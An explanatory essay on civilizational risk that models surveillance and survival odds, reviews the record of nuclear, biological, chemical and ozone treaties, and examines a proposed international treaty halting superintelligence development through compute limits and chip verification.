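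Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions milder measures, such as barring suspects from obtaining the necessary materials or requiring only people on a watch list to wear tags. Another option is to send anonymized footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens and involve the authorities only if at least 10 think it needs investigating. This would protect many innocent people, but it might also miss an attacker whose work looked like ordinary biology.

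Every stage of the system also has to work. The tag has to record the preparations, the software has to flag them, the officer has to recognize them, and the police have to arrive in time. If each stage works 99.99 per cent of the time and the stages fail independently, all four work about 99.96 per cent of the time. With 80 attempts a year, civilization would have about a 4 per cent chance of surviving a century.

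Other defences can make the institutions' job much easier, because an attack has to get past all of them. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) discusses a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg that multiplies the chances that a disaster starts, that it then grows to a large scale, and that it goes on to kill everyone. For the 80 attempts, three independent layers that each stopped 97.6 per cent of what reached them would together stop about 99.9987 per cent. Policing, filtered air and emergency shelters might together do what policing could not do alone, although Howes is unsure how many disasters fit the model.

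The layers may not be independent. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, considers backup systems that share power, cooling, software or staff. Contamination, for example, could both slow repairs and shorten the time people can survive without them. On Earth, a pandemic that made many police officers and doctors ill could weaken several layers at once.

It would also be very hard to tell whether the system was reliable enough. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* warns that a successful decade cannot establish that something is safe for a century. A world with a 10 per cent chance of surviving the century would still have a 79 per cent chance of getting through the first ten years. The police would have to stop about 228,000 attempts in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 76,000. At 80 attempts a year, that would take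 more than 2,800 years. Staged attacks could provide more tests, but only if they resembled real ones closely enough.

### How long a civilization might last

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses similar arithmetic to ask how long a civilization survives once many of its members can destroy it. His model has two inputs. E is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilization. P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilization survives for y years is then:

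C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, representing the leaders of the United States and Russia. He thinks biotechnology could make it far larger. To get an idea of how large, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. These articles had about 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on at least five articles. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms, but he thinks a few new inventions could quickly raise E to 10,000.

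If E is 10,000 and P is one in ten million, the median lifetime is about 700 years, and there is a 1 per cent chance of destruction within ten years. Sotos also imagines that hospitals employ a million people to design viruses that treat individual cancer patients. Even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, the median would again be about 700 years. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

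An earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos generalizes, gave a longer average time to extinction of 8,000 years. In that model, each of ten billion people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that killed about half the population. Humanity lasted longer partly because no single attack was likely to kill everyone, and because a smaller population contained fewer attackers.

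Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant, that people act independently, and that the first use always ends civilization. One objection is that somebody will eventually develop a defence, which would bring E down to zero. He replies that there may be a long series of different attacks, each needing its own defence, and that people would also have to manufacture the remedy, distribute it and decide to use it in time. These are good reasons to doubt that vaccines alone would be enough, but they are less convincing as objections to filtered air, which does not have to be redesigned for each new pathogen.

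The results depend heavily on the product of E and P. In the example with 10,000 people, that product is one civilization-ending event every thousand years. The earlier example of 80 attempts a year is 80,000 times that rate. With Sotos's figures, civilization would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century without any extra policing.

### Why the risk has to keep falling

Even a police force that meets the 90 per cent standard for a century will not protect civilization indefinitely. If the risk never changes, civilization has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 0.003 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) shows that anything with a constant annual risk of destruction, however small, has no chance of lasting forever.

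The hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it, therefore has to fall towards zero, and fast enough that the sum of all future hazards is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and risk, gives the chance of surviving forever as e^(−X), where X is that sum, so there is no chance of permanent survival if X is infinite.

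Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year. If it falls to a half of that in the second year, a third in the third and so on, the yearly hazards still add up without limit, and catastrophe is certain eventually. If it instead falls to a quarter in the second year, a ninth in the third and so on, they add up to only about 1.6 per cent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent. Slow but steady improvement can also be enough, since a hazard that starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by a hundredth of itself every year gives about a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever.

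A low, constant risk each year may be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about the next two centuries. But over longer periods, the police would have to keep improving, the number of capable attackers would have to keep falling, or a defence would have to end the vulnerability.

Stopping technological progress would not meet the condition if dangerous technologies already existed, because the hazard would stay above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growth could eventually reduce the hazard, possibly after an initial rise, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero.

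They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that the present danger is temporary. Their own explanation relies on a planner who chooses safety policies well and can carry them out. That comes close to assuming that the necessary institutions already exist.

Eubanks also describes lowering the hazard by making independent copies. If someone stored data on a hard drive with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, then added another drive every year and replaced any that failed, the data would have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. If there were also a constant chance of one event destroying all the drives, the data's chance of lasting forever would fall to zero. Settlements on other planets would help civilization in this way only if the same disaster could not reach them all.

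### How far to trust the inputs

The figure of 80 attempts a year may be much too high, even if there are 80 willing and able people. It is right only if everyone the police catch either tries again the next year or is replaced. If each person instead tried once, and two new attackers appeared each year, there would be about 280 attempts in a century instead of 8,000. At 99.9 per cent interception, the chance of surviving the century would then be 76 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

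There is little evidence about how many people would attempt an attack. Bostrom's two examples, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, are not enough to estimate a rate. The number might rise if the weapons became easier to make, or if one successful attack gave other people the idea. Bostrom also compares potential attackers with malicious hackers, some of whom are motivated by curiosity, ideology or extortion. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

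Willingness and ability may not be independent either. People with the patience to learn advanced biology may be less likely than most to want to destroy the world, but some people might learn it for that purpose. Sotos points out that a single capable person who is certain to act would bring the expected lifetime to zero, whatever everyone else was like.

Failures that happen together also change the result, sometimes for the better. Suppose the police stop every attempt except in one year out of a thousand, when their system breaks down and all 80 attempts succeed. They still stop 99.9 per cent of attempts on average. If one success ends civilization, the chance of surviving a century rises to 90 per cent, because 80 successes in one year are no worse than one. If each success destroys only a city, the average loss is still 8 cities a century, but 80 would be destroyed in the same year.

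Uncertainty about the inputs has a similar effect. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would shorten the predicted lifetime. This is true if P varies because some people are more dangerous than others, but uncertainty about how dangerous people are in general lengthens the predicted lifetime. Suppose the world is equally likely to face 80 attempts a year or none. If 99.9 per cent of attempts are intercepted, the chance of surviving a century is about 50 per cent. Using the average of 40 attempts a year would wrongly give about 2 per cent.

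Defenders can also learn. If the police began by stopping 99.9 per cent of 80 attempts a year and halved their failure rate every decade, the total expected number of successful attacks, over all future time, would be about 1.6. Civilization would have a 20 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with a 0.03 per cent chance of surviving a single century if the police did not improve. But attackers can learn from failed plots too, and if one success would end civilization, the police can learn only from the attempts they stop.

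## What treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on ozone have achieved

Governments have been trying since 1946 to control technologies that could kill enormous numbers of people, and their record is the best evidence of what agreements between states can do. A treaty protects its members from a cheat only if it passes four tests: somebody must detect the violation, somebody must show who was responsible, other states must compel the violator to stop, and all of this must happen faster than the danger develops. A treaty that fails one of these tests may still do a lot of good, since most states keep most of their promises, but it would not be enough against a technology that could devastate civilization after a single violation.

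### The plan to put an international authority in charge of the atom

In January 1946, US Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on atomic energy. The committee asked a board of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company, led the board, which largely followed the ideas of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The board's proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

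The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would control the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using material that the consultants wrongly believed the Authority could make unsuitable for weapons. This arrangement would make violations easier to recognize. An inspector at a nationally owned plant has to work out what the owners intend to do with their uranium. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, anybody else who enriches it is breaking the rules, whatever their reasons.

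The Authority would also do its own research, including on weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that an organization that only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognize new threats. The Authority's plants would be spread among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own territory, no country would have a large advantage.

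President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to seem to distrust the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also left most mining and refining to private companies and wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. In return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

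Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons, destroy them within three months, and only then decide how to check compliance. In late December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

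### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure would have happened even without some of its causes.

The order of the steps was a problem for both sides. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only its secret research and its secret uranium to bargain with, and that America wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Americans also wanted the bomb as a deterrent, because they were bringing their soldiers home from Europe, where they thought the Soviet army was a threat.

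Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors with enough freedom to find a secret bomb programme would also learn where to attack it. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought they would be far ahead for years, so an arms race did not worry them much. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, described the contrast between Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".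 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's stand on the veto probably mattered less than he thought. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power violated the agreement, cooperation in the United Nations would break down anyway. The other states would then have to decide whether to fight, and they could go to war with or without a vote.

While only the United States had atomic bombs, several generals favoured a preventive attack, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the country to threaten war. But the public was tired of fighting, American planners did not know where most of the targets were, and the country had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower could provide the necessary governance if it were dominant enough to impose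 a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The United States was not that dominant, even with its monopoly on atomic bombs.

Remarkably, though, a government with such a monopoly officially offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the recent war and the destruction of two cities, which made radical ideas seem reasonable, and partly to campaigning by scientists. They think very different circumstances might have saved the plan, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been military equals, but that better diplomacy would not have. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

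### Nuclear inspections since 1970

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is much less ambitious. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that no material is diverted to weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

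The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities on a large scale. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year and visited over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*).

South Africa is one of the NPT's successes. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them at the end of the Cold War, and joined the treaty in July 1991. The government disclosed the programme in March 1993. Inspectors then examined the records and facilities and found no reason to think that it had kept anything back. Their work made South Africa's disarmament believable, which mattered because neighbours who doubted it might have wanted weapons of their own. The inspections did not cause the disarmament, since South Africa's leaders had decided on it before joining the treaty.

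Inspections gave early warning of North Korea's weapons programme, but other countries failed to stop it. North Korea allowed inspections in 1992, and samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993, it refused to let inspectors visit two suspicious sites, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze its main reactor from 1994 until the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other countries had about thirteen years' warning and knew exactly who was responsible, but they could not find a way to stop it with consequences they were willing to accept.

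Inspectors do not always detect violations. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA responded by asking states to accept broader inspections under an agreement called the Additional Protocol.

The most serious dispute in 2026 is over Iran. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The inspectors never saw the plant, and Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that in November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was. They had also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA last estimated at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

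*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and in the quarter before November 2026 they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The bombing therefore did more than any resolution to reduce Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also made it much harder to know what Iran still has. *Iran* (Libnanews, 2026) cautions that the missing information is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium to weapons. The Security Council is also divided. Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda when it met to discuss the matter.

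The same dispute kept the treaty's review conference from agreeing on a document in May 2026. The United States insisted on a sentence criticizing Iran, while Iran objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and the last to produce one was in 2010. These documents require consensus, so a single government can block one. The treaty remains in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

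### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It took effect in March 1975 and has nearly 190 parties. It has no inspectorate, only a support office with a handful of staff. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

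The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records. At about the same time, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

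In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it. British and American officials learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory.

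So even after an accident killed dozens of people in a city of more than a million, the question took over a decade to settle. A programme without an accident would have been even harder to notice. The convention also did nothing to end the programme, which shrank because the Soviet Union was collapsing and defectors had exposed it. Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

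Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of its drug companies and its own defensive research. There was some truth in this, since the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, and someone who destroys a stock of bacteria can grow it again from a small sample. In 2022 governments set up a working group whose tasks include reconsidering verification, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

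### Chemical weapons with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, has a much stronger system. Its 193 parties must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff and also checks commercial chemical plants. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

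Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared total in July 2023. Both countries missed the final 2012 deadline by years, mainly because nerve gas is difficult and expensive to destroy safely. This is still the clearest case of disarmament under international inspection, and it eliminated an entire class of declared weapons.

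Syria is the worst failure. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed within weeks to join the convention, and it shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014. But the government had kept some of its weapons. It used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and in April 2018 it dropped chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people.

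A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organization assign blame itself. It blamed the government for the Douma attack in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack took place. By then the members had suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and its successors have been helping the OPCW look for remaining chemical weapons. The organization thinks there may be more than 100 sites that the old government never declared.

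### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, limits the production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has ratified it. The UN Environment Programme says countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. In a 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs.

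Monitoring has also exposed a breach of the ozone treaty. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, although countries were supposed to have stopped making it. In 2019, other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and emissions soon fell sharply.

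Detecting the illegal production of CFC-11 took about six years, and finding the region it came from took another year. Such a delay would be disastrous with a pathogen, but with CFC-11 it might set back the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, because the damage depends on the total amount that reaches the atmosphere over decades.

| Treaty | Detects violations? | Attributes them? | Compels compliance? | Faster than the danger? |
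|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Often, if inspectors have access | Yes, in most cases | Not in North Korea | There was time in North Korea, but states did not use it well |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not the Soviet programme | Not for over a decade | No | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stocks, yes; hidden ones, often not | Yes, but sometimes years later | Partly | No, for attacks |
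| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the damage is slow |

### What made the easier cases easy

Ozone depletion was easier to address partly because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Governments could control production at a few factories instead of regulating hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. Nuclear weapons have a similar bottleneck because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few countries can produce either.

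Nuclear programs are also visible. A uranium enrichment plant is a large industrial site with special equipment, and a nuclear test shakes the ground in a way that instruments on other continents can detect. CFCs are even easier to detect in one respect, because they end up in the air, where anyone can measure them without permission. Biological weapons leave few such traces until someone uses them.

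Companies could replace CFCs at a reasonable cost, and the largest producers expected to sell the replacements. The protocol made the choice easier by restricting trade with countries that stayed out and paying poorer countries to convert their factories. Chemical weapons also had a substitute, since armies that could defend themselves against gas usually had more use for high explosives. The superpowers therefore gave up little military strength by destroying nerve gas. But the Syrian government cheated when it was fighting for survival against people without gas masks.

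A black-ball technology could lack all of these advantages. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", the attackers could work in an ordinary laboratory, and they would not accept a substitute because their aim is to kill people. A treaty would directly bind only their government. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in its own factory in Japan. Police found traces of sarin near the cult's compound in late 1994 and planned a large raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March.

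Some of the advantages would also apply to other types of vulnerability. The "safe first strike" scenario involves only a few states with large arsenals, so detection might be fairly easy. But each state would have an enormous incentive to cheat, because a few hidden missiles could decide a war. In "worse global warming", anyone can measure the gas in the air, as with CFCs, but almost everyone produces it and the substitutes are expensive. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most AI development, that the technology is already widespread, and that it appears harder to verify than nuclear activity.

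### Does the failure to disarm show that cooperation cannot work?

Bostrom thinks the Cold War is evidence against relying on states to cooperate once a danger becomes clear. The two superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and everybody recognized the risk of annihilation. Getting rid of most of the warheads would have reduced that risk and, by his account, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. But decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He calls this the "most obvious collective action problem", and says the world could not solve it because nobody could enforce a treaty or make the parties accept a compromise.

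Events since he wrote fit this view. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure of that year's NPT conference partly on the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The final draft no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament or a successor to New START.

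Even Bostrom says that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties, and that no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, gives the NPT a central role in preventing this, while accepting that disarmament has been much harder. The number of warheads has also fallen by more than 80 per cent, to about 12,000 in 2025, though that is still enough to devastate civilization.

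It is also unclear whether disarmament failed because states could not cooperate. Many leaders kept nuclear weapons because they thought the weapons prevented war. If they were right, or sincerely believed it, then the two sides did not fail to reach an agreement they both wanted. This weakens Bostrom's example but is not very reassuring, because leaders might disagree in the same way about the next dangerous technology, especially if it makes them feel their own country is safer.

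Bostrom also considers whether states did not disarm because the risk was not great enough, and whether a greater danger would make them more willing to act. He calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat or stay out of an agreement. The record suggests that danger can create political will very quickly. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after Hiroshima, the Montreal Protocol came about two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within two months of Ghouta. But the problem was lastingly solved only for ozone, where compliance was cheap. In all three cases people acted after seeing the damage, which would be too late if the first disaster killed billions.

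### What survivorship does to the evidence

People can study these treaties only because civilization has survived, so the evidence could make the treaties look better than they are. In an invented example, someone might think the annual risk of a catastrophic nuclear war is equally likely to have been 0.1 per cent or 2 per cent. The chance of getting through 80 years without such a war would be 92 per cent at the lower risk and 20 per cent at the higher one. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the person should now be about 82 per cent confident in the lower figure.

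However, if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, nobody would have been left to observe it. Some philosophers argue that survival would then be no evidence about the risk, so the person's estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Others think survivors should reason in the ordinary way. The dispute matters much more for technologies that would leave no survivors than for nuclear weapons, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and could look back on the failure of the treaties.

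The technologies in the sample create a different bias. Civilization has survived, so every technology that states have tried to control has been a white or grey ball, in Bostrom's terms. Even an excellent record of controlling these could still be weak evidence of what would happen with a black ball.

The record may also make compliance look better than it is. Historians know about the Soviet biological programme because insiders talked and the Soviet Union collapsed. A smaller programme in a more stable country might still be secret. States that never wanted a weapon can also make a treaty look effective simply by signing it.

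Near misses are more useful evidence because people survive to report them. Bostrom notes that archives opened after the Cold War revealed a "disconcerting array" of practices and incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war. Historians still disagree about how close, but the incidents suggest that avoiding nuclear war was partly luck, and that judging by the outcome alone would give the treaties and the governments that signed them too much credit.

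## A worked case: proposals for an international halt to superintelligence

An agreement to stop developing superintelligence would have some of the advantages that helped earlier weapons treaties. Training the most powerful systems takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. But better training methods need fewer chips, and a small group of researchers could discover such methods without anyone noticing.

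In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The argument for the treaty does not depend on this claim, since Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

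### Who would join

The halt would have to cover every country, because whoever kept going would eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. The Council could admit other members later. A technical body would track chips, approve training and decide which research was too dangerous. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

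Countries that joined could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and to the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. The draft predicts that nearly every country would join as a result. That is plausible for countries that import all their chips, but North Korea has shown how much pressure a determined government can withstand.

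### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the rules limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written permission.
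- Below 10²², developers would not need permission.

By August 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then close to the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody can recall models that were released openly, so the draft would let people keep using existing models but forbid further training that uses more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

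Computation is a crude measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they note that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would stop fewer harmless models than a limit on computation, but it depends on tests that detect a dangerous model in time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that such tests exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

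### Tracking the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chips, and register it at a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so illegal training on unregistered chips would be possible but very slow.

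New chips would be easier to track than old ones because the industry is concentrated. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies make most of the memory these chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, much as nuclear inspectors follow enriched uranium. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, though China would be one of the two governments running the agreement.

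Chips that companies have already sold could be anywhere. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s, because they are enormous and use a lot of electricity, and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult. Governments would also have sales records and could question the technicians who build data centres.

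### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would also need to know whether a registered chip was running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses how one government could check this, and assumes that the other government might use all its resources to cheat.

| Check | Could governments use it now? | What it might miss |
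|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Yes, if they have access | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Projects whose staff all keep quiet |
| Slow connections between groups of chips, which hinder training but not ordinary use | Probably, with small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that need less communication |
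| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Not until both sides have a data centre they trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Chips that report their own location | Not until chips are more secure | Chips that someone has altered to report a false location |
| Secure processors that monitor each chip | No, although one version might take less than two years to design and test | Tampering, and chips without the processor |

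Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice. Most of the methods they studied need years of development, but inspectors with access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

That solution works least well where suspicion would be greatest. At military and other sensitive sites, the draft would give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated checks, most of which are not ready. The government would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify, and an intelligence agency would probably resist that strongly. The Baruch Plan ran into similar fears about inspectors in 1946.

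### Better methods could undo the limits

Better training methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might not find, would need about 32 years to train it. After five more years of progress at that rate, the same site could train an equally capable model in less than two months.

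Scher and colleagues therefore think controlling chips is not enough. They would also ban research into more efficient training, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. If the ban slowed progress to a factor of three every five years, the hidden site in the example would still need almost 11 years. A halt lasting decades thus depends heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

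A halt looks more manageable when so few people would need to be monitored. By one proposal's estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organizations that might break the rules. A large secret project would need many of these people, and some of them might report it.

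A small project would be harder to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely new approach to AI. Even within current methods, progress sometimes comes in jumps. One study they cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Satellites cannot detect an idea like that, so this part of the treaty resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

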